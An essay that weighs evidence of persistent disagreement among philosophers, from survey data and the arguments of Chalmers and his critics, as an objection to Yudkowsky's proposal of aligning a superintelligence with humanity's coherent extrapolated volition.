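# Persistent philosophical disagreement as an objection to aligning AI with extrapolated values

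## How much philosophers disagree, and why

Some proposals for advanced AI would have a system act on what people would want if they knew more and reasoned better, instead of on what they want today. The best known is Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. These proposals need people who think longer and better to reach roughly the same conclusions, or at least to agree on how to tell a better answer from a worse one. Academic philosophy is the closest thing to a long test of that assumption. Philosophers spend whole careers on questions such as what makes an act right, with easy access to each other's arguments, so how much they have come to agree is imperfect evidence of what more reflection would do.

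### Chalmers's thesis

The philosopher David Chalmers gives a precise version of the pessimistic reading of that record in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014). He grants that philosophy makes progress, but claims that there has been no "large collective convergence to the truth" on its big questions, and he defines nearly every word of that phrase.

The big questions are those philosophers themselves would list, such as how mind relates to body, whether there is a god, whether we have free will, and what the fundamental principles of morality are. Collective convergence is the increase in agreement on an answer across the whole community over some period. Chalmers counts only questions that were big at the start of the period, since a question stays on today's list partly because people disagree about it. To measure agreement, he suggests a variant of Krippendorff's alpha,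 equal to 1 − (Dₒ/Dₑ), where Dₒ is the observed disagreement between pairs of respondents and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Unanimity gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Convergence counts as large if it matches what mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists achieved on their own big questions over the same period.

The argument for the thesis has two premises. The empirical premise is that philosophers have not converged to this degree on any answers to the big questions, right or wrong. The bridging premise is that, if so, they have not converged to this degree on the right answers either. The second premise could fail because "large" is defined by comparison with science. Scientists might have converged strongly on falsehoods while philosophers moved slowly towards the truth. Chalmers thinks this implausible. He concedes that scientists eventually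 discard many theories, but argues that if each question is framed as a choice between a few broad options, they need only have settled on the right option to have converged on the truth.

Julia Smith (2024), in *Philosophical Agreement and Philosophical Progress*, also questions the link between agreement and truth. She starts from Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose 101 people vote independently on a yes-or-no question and each has a 60% chance of being right. The majority will then be right about 98% of the time. If each person's chance is 40%, the majority will be right about 2% of the time. So agreement is a sign of truth only in a group whose average member is more likely to be right than wrong, and Smith argues that for many philosophical questions we have no good reason to think philosophers are. Her evidence is the psychology of "myside bias", the habit of weighing evidence in favour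 of what one already believes. In a 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two invented studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it does not, and each camp found the study that supported its own view more convincing. Later work found that intelligence does not protect against this bias. Applying these findings to professional philosophers is an inference, but if Smith is right, the bridging premise looks safer than before, since agreement among scientists would be the better guide to truth. It would also mean that philosophers could one day agree without giving anyone a reason to think them right, which is a problem for anyone who hopes that reflection will deliver answers.

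### What the surveys found

Chalmers had some data for the empirical premise. In 2009 he and David Bourget sent the PhilPapers Survey to about 2,000 philosophers in 99 leading departments in North America, Europe and Australasia, most of them in the analytic, English-language tradition. About 47% replied. Each of the 30 questions offered two to four positions, and respondents could accept or lean towards one, or give some other answer.

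Only one position, that there is a world outside our minds and we can know about it, drew more than 80%. Six more drew over 60%, and on the other 23 questions the leading view had less than 60%. Chalmers identifies eight of the thirty questions as descendants of the old big questions, and a view passed 60% on only two of those, God and the external world. In meta-ethics, 56% favoured moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true independently of anyone's attitudes, while 28% favoured anti-realism and 16% gave some other answer. On what makes acts right, 26% favoured deontology, which puts duties first, 24% consequentialism, which looks to outcomes, and 18% virtue ethics, which starts from good character. The largest group, 32%, chose none of the three outright.

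These figures measure agreement at one moment, so they can't show whether philosophers are converging. Chalmers says that a proper test of the thesis would need the same survey from 1809 and 1909, with matching surveys of mathematicians and physicists. Those surveys don't exist, but a second PhilPapers Survey, in 2020, repeated the thirty questions and added seventy. The organisers widened the population to 7,685 philosophers, of whom 1,785 (23%) replied. In that wider group, 62% favoured moral realism and 26% anti-realism. Respondents could now endorse several positions at once, and 37% accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics, 32% deontology and 31% consequentialism.

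Because both the population and the answer options had changed, those numbers do not show a trend. For that one has to look at departments like those of 2009 and count only people who chose a single position:

| Question | Position | 2009 (%) | 2020 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-ethics | Moral realism | 56.4 | 59.9 |
| | Moral anti-realism | 27.7 | 25.8 |
| | Other | 15.9 | 14.3 |
| Normative ethics | Deontology | 25.9 | 22.5 |
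| | Consequentialism | 23.6 | 21.3 |
| | Virtue ethics | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| | Other | 32.3 | 38.0 |
| Mind | Physicalism | 56.5 | 57.4 |
| | Non-physicalism | 27.1 | 25.8 |
| | Other | 16.4 | 16.8 |

Moral realism gained a little between 2009 and 2020. In normative ethics no theory gained, and more people declined to pick just one. The largest shifts on the survey were on fairly technical questions, such as whether the standards for "knowing" something change with context. Philosophers who answered both times moved even less. Dellsén, Lawler and Norton note in *Would Disagreement Undermine Progress?* that, in this group, the biggest gain for any view that already led in 2009 was 2.1 percentage points, for the psychological view of personal identity. Eleven years is a short time in philosophy, so this is weak evidence about what would happen over centuries, but it is evidence against the idea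 that the field was moving rapidly toward agreement in 2009.

Asking only the specialists doesn't help much either. Among those who took a side in the 2020 survey, 78% of philosophers of religion were theists, compared with 17% of other respondents. The specialists may have seen something that others missed, or believers may be more likely to take up the subject, and the survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. Even the order of questions affected answers in one famous case. The share of respondents who would divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one differed by almost twelve percentage points depending on whether they had first considered pushing a man off a footbridge to stop it. Few other pairs of questions showed a comparable effect.

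### A longer record

Chalmers compares long-term progress in mathematics and philosophy using two lists of problems. In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert listed 23 open problems. By Chalmers's count, mathematicians had clearly solved about ten of them when he wrote and partly solved seven more, with corresponding degrees of agreement. In 1912 Bertrand Russell published *The Problems of Philosophy*. Philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of Russell's problems since, and have come close on almost none. The comparison is informative but rough, because Hilbert was setting an agenda for researchers, while Russell was introducing beginners to questions that had already resisted centuries of effort. One would therefore expect Hilbert's list to fare better even if the two fields were equally good at what they do.

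Daniel Stoljar, in *Is there Progress in Philosophy?*, argues that the historical record supports optimism, provided one is clear about what a philosophical problem is and what would count as solving it. His central point, as Dellsén and colleagues report it, is that philosophers did converge on many of the big questions of earlier times, but successor questions with the same names hide this. On this view, there have been several mind-body problems, and some of them have agreed solutions. Peter Slezak (2018), in a paper with the same title, replies that Stoljar avoids the historical evidence and that some controversies about the mind are essentially unchanged since the seventeenth century. The dispute depends largely on when a question counts as new. If every sharpening of terms creates a new question, solved problems will be easy to find, even though the question of how consciousness fits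 into the physical world remains unanswered. Chalmers allows that if recent shifts, such as the one towards atheism, were towards the truth, then perhaps 10–20% more philosophers in 2009 held true views on the big questions of 1809 than did in 1809.

Another reply is that philosophers disagree on the big questions but agree on much else. In *Extensive Philosophical Agreement and Progress*, Bryan Frances sorts the agreed claims into three groups. Some are about reasons, such as the claim that general relativity seriously challenges the view that only the present exists. Others are basic claims, such as that a belief can be reasonable and still false, and the rest are conditional claims about what follows if some disputed view is true. He suspects that more than 90% of philosophers would accept most of his basic examples. He also thinks a team of physicists could easily write thirty questions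 on which physicists would disagree as much as philosophers did in 2009.

Chalmers accepts most of this, which is why his thesis includes the word "big". He adds that philosophers are especially good at agreeing on negative claims. When he asked informally online for arguments that nearly all philosophers regard as successful, most of the suggestions were arguments against some fairly specific view. His standard example is the rejection of the old definition of knowledge as justified true belief. Someone who reads the right time from a stopped clock has a justified true belief but does not seem to know the time. Even here, philosophers may agree less than he supposed, since 24% of those who answered the relevant question in 2020 accepted or leaned towards the old definition, though some may have read the option loosely. Frances concedes that philosophers rarely know the answers to the questions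 that gripped their predecessors a century before, and that this is clearly not true of astronomers, physicists, chemists and biologists. This concession is very close to Chalmers's thesis.

### Whether disagreement rules out progress

Dellsén and colleagues argue that even if the thesis is right, it does not follow that philosophy has made little progress. They reconstruct two arguments for that conclusion and find a bad step in each.

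One argument from disagreement to a lack of progress depends on a claim about knowledge. If equally able and well-informed colleagues reject my answer, I have some reason to doubt my reasoning, so perhaps nobody in a divided field knows the answer, and without knowledge there is no progress. Dellsén and colleagues find the claim about doubt plausible but reject the claim that progress needs knowledge. Researchers in a young science with a history of failed theories have reason to distrust their latest theory, but if it is correct, they have surely made progress.

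The other argument, which they draw from Chalmers, is that a field without convergence has no collective answer, and a field with no collective answer has not progressed. They ask how much agreement would be enough. If the threshold is 80%, then a rise from 75% to 85% of experts holding the right answer is progress and a rise from 65% to 75% is not, which seems arbitrary. They propose instead that a field progresses when its experts' answers get closer to the truth on average. Suppose everyone holds a theory that scores 0.4 on some scale of closeness to the truth, and then half of them move to a theory that scores 0.8. The average rises to 0.6, so the field has progressed even though it has gone from consensus to an even split.

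This is a good argument about the word "progress", but it barely affects Chalmers's own thesis. He calls himself a pluralist about progress and never says that convergence is the only kind. In his view, agreement gives a community collective knowledge. A seriously divided community cannot be said to know an answer, even if one of its members does. At the end of their paper, Dellsén and colleagues similarly concede that disagreement makes it hard to tell which changes of view are improvements. That may be tolerable for a philosopher, but it is much worse for someone who wants to build a machine that acts on the improved view, because that person has to be able to recognise it.

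In *Disagreement, Progress, and the Goal of Philosophy*, Arnon Keren argues against the pessimists that if philosophy has a primary goal, it is to understand philosophical problems, and that philosophers can achieve this without agreeing on the answers. Many of his colleagues seem to agree about the goal. In a 2020 survey, 56% of respondents named understanding among the most important aims of philosophy, while 42% named truth or knowledge. Asked how much progress there is in philosophy, 47% said a little, 42% a lot and only 4% none. Chalmers had expected almost anyone deeply involved in philosophy to share his pessimistic view of its progress, and Keren points out that these figures do not support that expectation. However, the question did not define "progress", so someone who answered "a lot" may have been thinking of understanding and may agree with Chalmers about convergence.

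### Why arguments do not settle things

Mathematicians and scientists can compel agreement on surprising conclusions because they start from premises that almost everyone accepts, which are axioms in mathematics and observations in science. Philosophers can rarely get that far from premises that almost everyone accepts. Chalmers attributes this to "premise deniability", meaning that almost any argument for a strong philosophical conclusion has a premise or an inference that opponents can reject without much difficulty.

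The zombie argument against physicalism, which Chalmers has long defended, illustrates this. A zombie here is a creature physically identical to a conscious human but with no inner experience.

1. We can conceive of zombies without contradiction.
2. If we can conceive of them without contradiction, they are possible, in the sense that there could have been a world with zombies in it.
3. If they are possible, the physical facts alone do not guarantee consciousness, and physicalism is false.

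A committed physicalist who meets the zombie argument rarely gives up physicalism. She rejects the conclusion and then works out which premise to reject. She might say that we only seem to conceive of zombies, much as someone might seem to conceive of a largest prime number. Or she might grant that zombies are conceivable but deny that this makes them possible. People could once conceive of water that was not H₂O, though many philosophers hold that such water is impossible. Either reply needs further explanation, but both are much easier to defend than denying an axiom of arithmetic or the result of a well-replicated experiment.

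In 2009, about half of the philosophers surveyed rejected one of the first two steps, but they disagreed about which. Some 16% called zombies inconceivable, 36% called them conceivable but impossible, 23% called them possible, and 25% gave some other answer. In comparable departments in 2020, the figures were 13%, 37%, 20% and 30%.

In response to the zombie argument, physicalists worked out more careful versions of their view, with accounts of why our concepts of experience should make zombies seem possible when they are not. Chalmers thinks arguments usually have this effect, eliminating crude versions of a theory and leaving refined versions in their place. In ethics, critics objected that simple utilitarianism would let a surgeon kill one patient for organs to save several others. Some utilitarians responded by moving to a two-level theory, on which people should mostly follow ordinary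 moral rules and reserve the weighing of consequences for judging those rules.

New methods have run into the same difficulty. A finding in neuroscience or a theorem in logic bears on a big philosophical question only if a further premise connects them, and that premise is often about as controversial as the conclusion. Chalmers allows a few partial exceptions, such as the effect of evolutionary theory on belief in God, and notes that they are much rarer in ethics. Skill does not seem to reduce disagreement either, since his impression is that the best philosophers disagree about as much as the rest. These observations are about which arguments persuade people. Some premises that philosophers deny may still be true, and an ideally rational person might recognize this.

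### Seven explanations

Chalmers admits that premise deniability is a shallow explanation of philosophical disagreement, since it leaves open why philosophical premises are so easy to deny. He considers seven explanations for this.

The explanation philosophers most favour is that questions stop being called philosophical once they are solved. Physics, psychology, economics and linguistics all grew out of philosophy, and when people find a way to settle a question decisively, they found a new science to study it. The questions that remain are bound to look intractable. Chalmers accepts that this happens but raises two difficulties. First, the new sciences often left the original question unanswered. Psychologists, for example, have learned a great deal about the mind without settling how it relates to the body. Second, the explanation shows why whatever we still call philosophy will contain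 little agreement, but not why the questions in it are hard to settle. Unless it is sheer luck that physics got its methods first, something about the remaining questions must make them resistant.

Anti-realism is one explanation for why philosophers don't converge. A fact of the matter can draw people towards the same opinion, and without one there is no reason to expect agreement. Chalmers has some sympathy with this view of ethics, and it is the explanation that matters most to anyone who expects reflection to uncover shared values. But it cannot explain all the disagreement. Most philosophers are realists about at least some of the disputed areas, and a moral anti-realist still has to explain why philosophers fail to agree on whether moral realism is true.

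Philosophers may also be talking past each other. If two people mean different things by "free will", they can both be right when one says that we have it and the other says that we do not. Chalmers thinks that much of the debate about free will and about language is verbal in this way, and that clarifying the words is real progress. Often, however, a substantive dispute remains after the words are clarified. He finds it quite implausible that disputes about the mind-body problem and many questions about what one ought to do are merely verbal.

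Chalmers deals with the other four explanations more briefly. Philosophy may be further from clear data than science is, but so are mathematics and theories of the distant past, and saying that philosophers lack the data to settle their questions nearly restates the problem. The profession may also reward dissent. According to *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026), philosophers have adopted a scientific model of inquiry, in which researchers work on small, tractable questions, but remain deeply suspicious of taking another expert's answer on trust, which would fit this explanation. Chalmers doubts that such factors could account for the whole difference between the mind-body problem and, say, the human genome project. Human psychology may be badly suited to philosophy, and evolution may explain why, since our ancestors gained nothing from being good at it. But mathematicians agree with one another,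 even though our ancestors gained nothing from being good at abstract mathematics either.

Chalmers thinks all seven explanations may be partly right but that together they still fall short. Only anti-realism and distance from data address what makes philosophical questions special. Anti-realism applies only in some areas, and distance from data barely goes beyond restating the puzzle. A full explanation would have to describe both the questions and the minds that try to answer them, and show why the two fit so badly. Chalmers compares the questions to a lock and the minds to a key. He leans towards the view that the fault lies in our minds, in which case a better mind might answer the questions, but he allows that they may be hard for any mind.

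## Coherent extrapolated volition and the objection from disagreement

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal about what goal to give a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, once its builders know how to make it pursue whatever goal they choose. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, offered it as an alternative to programming in a few moral principles. He thought anyone who tried that would get some of the principles wrong, and a powerful enough AI would then permanently impose the mistake on humanity. Disagreement was also part of the reason for the proposal. No list of principles commands general assent, and Yudkowsky hoped to do without one by asking what people would come to want. The objection from disagreement is that people would still disagree, either in what they would come to want or about the instructions for working it out.

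### Extrapolating one person's wishes

Yudkowsky starts with Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred wrongly guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box. Someone who knows the diamond is in box B but gives him box A has done what Fred said without helping him. Fred's volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B, because he would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was.

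Suppose we ask Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, what the code of a superintelligence should look like. He would need years of education to answer, including on moral questions he does not yet know how to ask. Yudkowsky grants that different possible future Freds would probably write different AIs, and wonders whether today's Fred would recognise any of them as himself.

The idealisation procedure, which Yudkowsky calls the "dynamic", is the set of rules for getting from the present Fred to an improved one. In his version Fred knows more, as with the diamond. He also thinks faster, and so sees that he can reach a banana with three ropes and a teddy bear instead of the elaborate rig he had planned. He is more the person he wishes he were. Yudkowsky imagines that Fred has decided to kill a man named Steve, supposedly to protect others but really out of hatred, even though he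 believes that hatred is never a reason to kill. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified, so the killing is not part of his volition. Finally, Fred has "grown up farther together" with everyone else, meaning that the AI should model people arguing with and influencing one another, not developing in isolation.

In the murder case, the procedure has to favor one part of Fred over another. Yudkowsky's rule is that Fred's own view of which desires should count decides which part prevails. Years later, he restated the proposal in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry on the reference site Arbital, where he admits that greater self-control raises further questions about which parts of the self should control the others.

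Yudkowsky uses three measures, which he calls ad hoc, to describe how far to trust the result. Spread is unpredictability. For example, Fred might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can compute. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when Fred would not want a banana if he got one but would complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the present Fred. At short distance he would readily agree, at medium distance he would find it obvious only after long education and argument, and at long distance he would find it incomprehensible.

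Spread matters most for philosophical disagreement. If Fred would become a utilitarian after reading one set of books and a Kantian after reading them in another order, his volition has a large spread on many moral questions, even though he would end up confident either way.

### Combining everyone's wishes

Yudkowsky wants the AI to act on wishes that cohere, meaning that many people's extrapolated volitions strongly agree on a point, with little spread or muddle and no strong disagreement. This is not a majority vote, and in his example a minor, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, unmuddled preference of 10%. He gives no formula for weighing numbers against strength, and no unit for comparing the strength of different people's wishes. If influence were headcount times strength, the 10% would prevail once they cared more than six times as much. He also counts a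 wish as stronger if it rests on a "more settled philosophy", but this does little to resolve a dispute between a convinced Kantian and a convinced utilitarian, whose philosophies are both settled and whose wishes would mostly cancel out.

Yudkowsky makes it easier to block coherence than to create it, and requires less agreement to prevent an outcome than to steer towards a specific one. Suppose our distant future selves have an 80% probability of placing enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't follow. That may not be a reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but it probably is a reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. If human wishes turn out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down, rather than guess, so that the attempt fails visibly and safely.

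Yudkowsky had second thoughts about the rules on coherence and influence within two days, and he left both views in the text. He feared that if every change needed a compromise, people could never get far from the programmers' first attempt. He therefore moved the rules out of the core of the proposal. They might still appear in the starting procedure, but only if they would not get in the way of replacing it with a better one. He was thus least committed to the part of CEV that makes it look safe in the face of disagreement, which is its caution.

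In the Arbital entry, he also reserves CEV for a very advanced AI whose builders are extremely confident that they can align it with a complicated target. He argues that a first AI should instead have a limited task, such as removing the immediate danger from other AI projects, partly because even phrases like "know more" seem complicated and value-laden.

### When extrapolated wishes conflict

Someone who cites philosophical disagreement against CEV may mean that people's wishes would still conflict after extrapolation, or that the designers cannot agree on, or justify, the philosophical assumptions in the procedure itself. CEV includes a reasonable but limited answer to the first objection.

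The reply to the objection from disagreement is that the AI should act only where people's extrapolated wishes cohere. In the Arbital entry's example, nearly everyone would want not to be turned into paperclips, but people would still disagree about pizza toppings, so the AI should prevent the first and not interfere with the second. Disagreement in ethical theory need not prevent this kind of agreement. Deontologists, consequentialists and virtue ethicists will, with rare exceptions, object to an AI that kills everyone.

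Yudkowsky accepted in 2004 that if nothing coheres, there may be nothing humanity can be said to want. He would let the designers try a few other plausible definitions of "want", but not force an answer. The Arbital entry makes a stronger claim, that if coherence failed everywhere, the designers would probably have picked a silly way of construing people's volitions. This makes the proposal harder to test, because if every failure is blamed on the definition, no result could show that human wishes really do conflict. The entry also warns against trying a dozen definitions, since the one that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were hidden.

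An AI that ignores everything contested may have little guidance left. Yudkowsky guessed that people would want only "emergency first aid" from it, with the rest of the future left to them. Preventing extinction would presumably qualify. But leaving a contested question open can amount to deciding it. Yudkowsky imagines a rule that lets anyone with enough computing power create innocent conscious beings and torture them. If human wishes did not cohere on whether to forbid this, an AI that waited for agreement would in effect permit it.

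Giving weight to minorities who care strongly helps here. According to the Arbital entry, a small group who care a great deal about animals should be able to protect them, since most people would gain little from hurting them once a superintelligence had made everyone rich. But this works only when the other side doesn't care much. Some people's extrapolated wish might be to fill the galaxy with happy people, while others' might be to leave it empty. Both can describe their aim as preventing something terrible, so the lower threshold for prevention doesn't favour either. Yudkowsky would ask how narrow a slice of the possible futures each side wants to reach or avoid, but he offers no way to measure this.

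Extrapolated wishes might also cohere on something dreadful. In 2004, Yudkowsky considered it a real possibility that 80% of extrapolated humanity would vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. He refused to rule this out with a bill of rights, because he thought programmers who wrote one would be taking over the world. They could only decline to run the AI or appoint a "Last Judge" to approve or reject the result. The Arbital entry describes a more elaborate safeguard, in which the extrapolated volition of the project's contributors gets a vote on the result of extrapolating all humanity's volition. If the vote is against, the AI tries again without the parts of people that would ignore everyone else's welfare if they had unchecked power. If the second vote is also against, the AI shuts down. This may well be an improvement, but the designers have to make this change to the procedure before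 anyone's extrapolated volition can advise them.

### Who chooses the procedure?

Yudkowsky saw that one cannot use the extrapolation procedure to choose the procedure itself. Asking what definition of wisdom people would adopt if they were wiser already requires a definition of "wiser". One can instead ask what definition they would adopt if they knew more and thought faster, then let those improved people revise the definition, and so on. He hoped that an adequate starting procedure could replace itself with a better one in this way. But he conceded that different adequate starting points might lead to different end points, each the best by its own standard. This did not trouble him much, as long as the result was a nice place to live. That condition is itself a moral judgement, which people who favour different starting points may not share.

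The most direct use of philosophy's record against such a plan came from Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written widely on decision theory and AI. Dai (2013), in *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame*, was responding to the plans of Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, for a small team to build a "Friendly AI" (FAI), one that is safe and beneficial. The researcher Carl Shulman had said that such a team should ideally adopt very high standards of proof and abandon any design it could not show to be safe. Dai's argument runs roughly as follows:

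1. Any design for a Friendly AI makes many philosophical assumptions, explicitly or not, and many of them may become permanent once the AI is running.
2. Philosophers have taken many steps in the right direction, but have fully solved virtually no significant problem, in the sense of agreeing that some answer can be the last word.
3. When a problem resembles earlier ones on which people were too optimistic and met unforeseen trouble, the record of those attempts is a better guide than the details of the new plan.
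4. So a team is very unlikely to have complete and correct answers to the philosophical problems in its design, and cannot expect to show to a very high standard that the design is safe.

The third premise is the "outside view", which Dai worded largely as Yudkowsky himself had. Dai asked why one would aim for that outcome if the conclusion is foreseeable. The argument is about what a team could justifiably be sure of. It allows that the questions have right answers, and even that a team might happen to find them.

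In the same thread, the AI researcher Paul Christiano questioned whether a good outcome requires solving such problems. Another commenter raised the familiar objection that solved problems stop being called philosophy. Someone replied by quoting an early statement of Chalmers's argument, which includes questions that were big in the past.

Dai's own answer was that the problems that left philosophy after someone solved them were generally ones where people could easily check a proposed solution, by going through a proof or running an experiment. The philosophical problems in designing a Friendly AI do not seem to be like that, so success with the easier ones is little evidence about them. The commenter objected that nobody can tell in advance which problems will turn out to be easy. That is a fair point about history, since a seventeenth-century philosopher could hardly have foreseen which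 questions about the mind experiments would answer. It is less help to a team that has to decide whether its design is safe. The team would need a way to check its answers before it switched the AI on, and the hope that one may turn up later would not meet Shulman's standard.

Yudkowsky expects the real answers to hard philosophical problems to fit on a page or less once people have cleared away the confusion. Dai replied that short answers can be hard to find. For example, the P versus NP question asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, and its answer is just yes or no. A proof can establish the answer in mathematics, but in philosophy, he said, we can only gain confidence in an idea slowly, as attempts to find holes in it keep failing.

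Yudkowsky also denied that the record applied to him, because he did not consider the disputing philosophers part of his reference class, the group of past cases from which one forecasts. They seemed to him to think and approach problems in completely different ways than he did, and those who can't agree on free will seemed "like entirely different sorts of creatures". He said he would take more notice if someone like Gary Drescher, a writer who had reached the same solution to free will as he had, had spent decades on another of his problems using similar methods.

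Dai worried that Yudkowsky would find wrong answers and believe them, rather than find none. Yudkowsky had often said that he had solved metaethics, but Dai had read the solution and found it wholly unsatisfactory. Dai also asked about other possible members of the class, such as the inventors of utilitarianism and Bayesian decision theory, who missed problems that people later found in their ideas. He offered himself as another, since he had independently come up with some of the same ideas about decision theory. He reported that even Drescher was not highly confident of one view of decisions on which a solution to free will might depend.

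Dai has the stronger argument here. It is reasonable to discount the failures of people who used bad methods, but a thinker with no relevant predecessors has no record of success to point to either. When nobody can check the answer, the thinker has little to rely on except a sense of being right, which many philosophers on opposite sides have had. In a later post in *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai recalled repeatedly accusing both Yudkowsky and the whole of academic philosophy of being overconfident in their philosophical reasoning.

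### Two scientists and an electron

The Arbital entry argues that people can agree on a procedure while disagreeing about its results. In its example, two honest scientists disagree about the electron's mass. Millikan says it is 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams, and Nannikan says it is 9.1 × 10⁻³⁴ grams. Neither wants the other's number programmed into an AI, and both would reject a compromise of 9.1 × 10⁻³¹ grams, which neither believes. But they might both accept an AI that starts with a preference for simple hypotheses, updates on evidence by the rules of probability, and reaches its own conclusion. In the same way, people who disagree about ethics might all accept CEV.

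The scientists can agree because they are asking the same question and because experiments have settled many questions like it. Neither condition clearly holds in ethics. The entry concedes that people probably do not all have the same implicit moral questions in mind. Premise deniability also applies to arguments for a procedure. Someone who thinks that moral knowledge comes from revelation has no reason to accept that more facts and faster thought lead towards it. Yudkowsky wrote in 2012 that philosophical problems are hard because we don't know what procedure would output the right answer, not because the computation is too long. If that is true of ethics, Millikan and Nannikan are in a much better position than the people who are supposed to resemble them.

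Even the scientists' method involves philosophy. The essay *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* gives the example of an AI that maximises expected utility and updates by Bayes's rule from a fixed "prior", the set of probabilities it assigns before seeing any evidence. However intelligent, such an AI could not realise that its prior was wrong. Millikan and Nannikan could therefore agree on a method that contains a mistake they share.

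An argument for CEV based on fairness survives. People accept a coin toss without believing that it finds the truth, and they might accept CEV in the same way before anyone knows its output. According to the Arbital entry, Alice cannot easily persuade Carol and Dennis that the AI should follow her extrapolated volition and not Bob's, so they may as well all settle on extrapolating everyone. But people can also dispute who counts as "everyone" and how much weight each person gets. A commenter on the entry lists several rival weightings, including equal weight for every living person, equal weight for every human who has ever lived, and weight in proportion to present influence. The commenter adds that if the aim is to avoid conflict, the natural scheme would give each person enough influence to have no reason to defect, and that an equal vote would sharply reduce the influence of nearly every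 researcher, investor and regulator involved. Agreement on a procedure could still prevent conflict, but it would not be evidence that the procedure gets ethics right.

### A baseline that favours the worst 1%

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed handling disagreement between ethical theories with a kind of parliament, in which delegates bargain and can concentrate their influence on what matters most to them. The Arbital entry uses this idea to explain how minorities could protect what they care about. Bargaining needs a baseline, which is what happens if there is no deal. In Bostrom's original version, each delegate then has an equal chance of becoming dictator, an apparently fair assumption that turned out to have a disastrous consequence.

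Thomas Cederborg, who writes about which goals people should give a powerful AI, noticed what this does when a few people want to harm others. Suppose 1% of the population sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else. Give the others' good outcome a value of 1 and an outcome with nothing in it a value of 0, and let hell be 100 times as bad as the good outcome is good. If bargaining fails, there is a 99% chance that one of the others becomes dictator and a 1% chance that one of the hell-makers does. Assuming that the others would all bring about the good outcome, the baseline is worth this much to them:

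0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

A deal that gives the other 99% nothing is worth 0 to them, which is better than the baseline. The 1% can therefore demand control of all the resources in exchange for not creating hell, and the others do better by accepting. If the hell-makers are only 0.1% of the population, the baseline is worth 0.999 − 0.1 = 0.899, so they can still extract about a tenth of what the others would otherwise have had. The threat works because the hell-makers really would create hell as dictator. The delegates would have no reason to make concessions to someone who was bluffing.

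Yudkowsky accepted the point in a 2023 note. He called it more than sufficient reason not to use a random dictator as the baseline, and added that anyone who could not reliably spot the problem, "potentially including Eliezer", was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV. This supports Dai's fear of a wrong answer that looks right, because giving everyone an equal chance sounds like a neutral starting point. It also shows that argument can settle some questions about the procedure. But the agreement was only to reject a fairly specific proposal, which is the kind of agreement Chalmers says philosophers are good at. Designers would still have to choose another baseline, and Cederborg's example does not determine which.

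## Would more capable reasoners agree?

Surveys measure disagreement among actual philosophers, while extrapolation concerns people who know more and reason better. The surveyed disagreement is evidence about those people only if its causes would remain after the improvements. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen calls an argument successful if it would convince ideal reasoners who began with no opinion, even with an ideal opponent arguing against it. He suggests that no argument for a substantive philosophical conclusion meets this standard. In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, Chalmers replies that the record of human disagreement falls far short of showing this, because human beings are too far from ideal.

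### Ideal reasoners and human limits

Chalmers is optimistic that ideal reasoners would agree because of his scrutability thesis. It holds that all truths follow a priori (by reasoning alone) from the empirical truths about the world's basic natural properties and laws. Roughly, this means that people who knew those empirical truths and reasoned ideally could reach the correct answers to philosophical questions, and would therefore agree.

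If the thesis is true, people can fail to converge for four reasons: there is no truth to find, they mean different things by the same words, they lack some of the fundamental facts, or they reason badly. Chalmers thinks bad reasoning explains many of the hardest cases in philosophy. Extrapolation could help with bad reasoning, missing facts and confused terms, but not where there is no truth to find. Chalmers takes that possibility seriously in ethics. The thesis is also easy to deny, since many philosophers think that even a complete description of how the world is does not entail how it ought to be. Chalmers notes that one could add fundamental moral principles to the starting truths, but then even an ideal reasoner might have no way of knowing them.

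Van Inwagen argues that humans probably can't ever answer the big philosophical questions. Suppose some level of intelligence is enough to answer them. Humans are unlikely to be far above that level, given how little progress they have made, and it would be a coincidence if they were exactly at it. So they are probably below it. Chalmers replies that humans already seem to be just barely at the level needed for a vast range of scientific and mathematical questions. If so, they may be at a threshold where very many questions become answerable over time, and it would be no great coincidence if philosophical questions were among them. This reply removes van Inwagen's reason for thinking that humans fall short, but it gives no reason to think that they are capable enough, and Chalmers leaves the matter open.

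It may not matter much for extrapolation who is right. Chalmers suggests that if humans do fall below the threshold, they could enhance their own intelligence, or build more intelligent artificial beings who would build still more intelligent ones, until some successor could answer the big questions. Bostrom speculates that the human cortex is badly suited to philosophy, and that "our most celebrated philosophers are like dogs walking on their hind legs". If so, humans' poor record in philosophy would be weak evidence about how a better kind of mind would do. But both writers assume here that more intelligence would eventually bring philosophical ability, and neither explains how anyone would know that it had.

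### Two ways to build a better philosopher

Matthew Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog in *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), puts the odds at about 60% that people could, at least in principle, build AIs able to answer important moral questions correctly. He thinks it likely that even AIs that fell short would get closer to the truth than humans. One of his reasons is that philosophy needs few experiments, so progress could be quick once there are many capable AIs. Another is that those AIs could devise better ways of doing philosophy.

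Adelstein also argues from human evolution. Evolution selected people for reproduction, not philosophy, yet they seem to know things they cannot check, such as that stars continue to exist after they recede beyond the visible universe. If humans gained philosophical knowledge as a by-product, AI developers who aim for it directly should do better. Adelstein's examples make this argument weaker than it looks. His example of knowledge about a hard question is his own answer to a disputed probability puzzle, and he invites readers who disagree to substitute an example of their own. His less controversial examples are mostly rejections of specific theories, such as average utilitarianism, and Chalmers already grants that philosophers are good at rejecting such theories.

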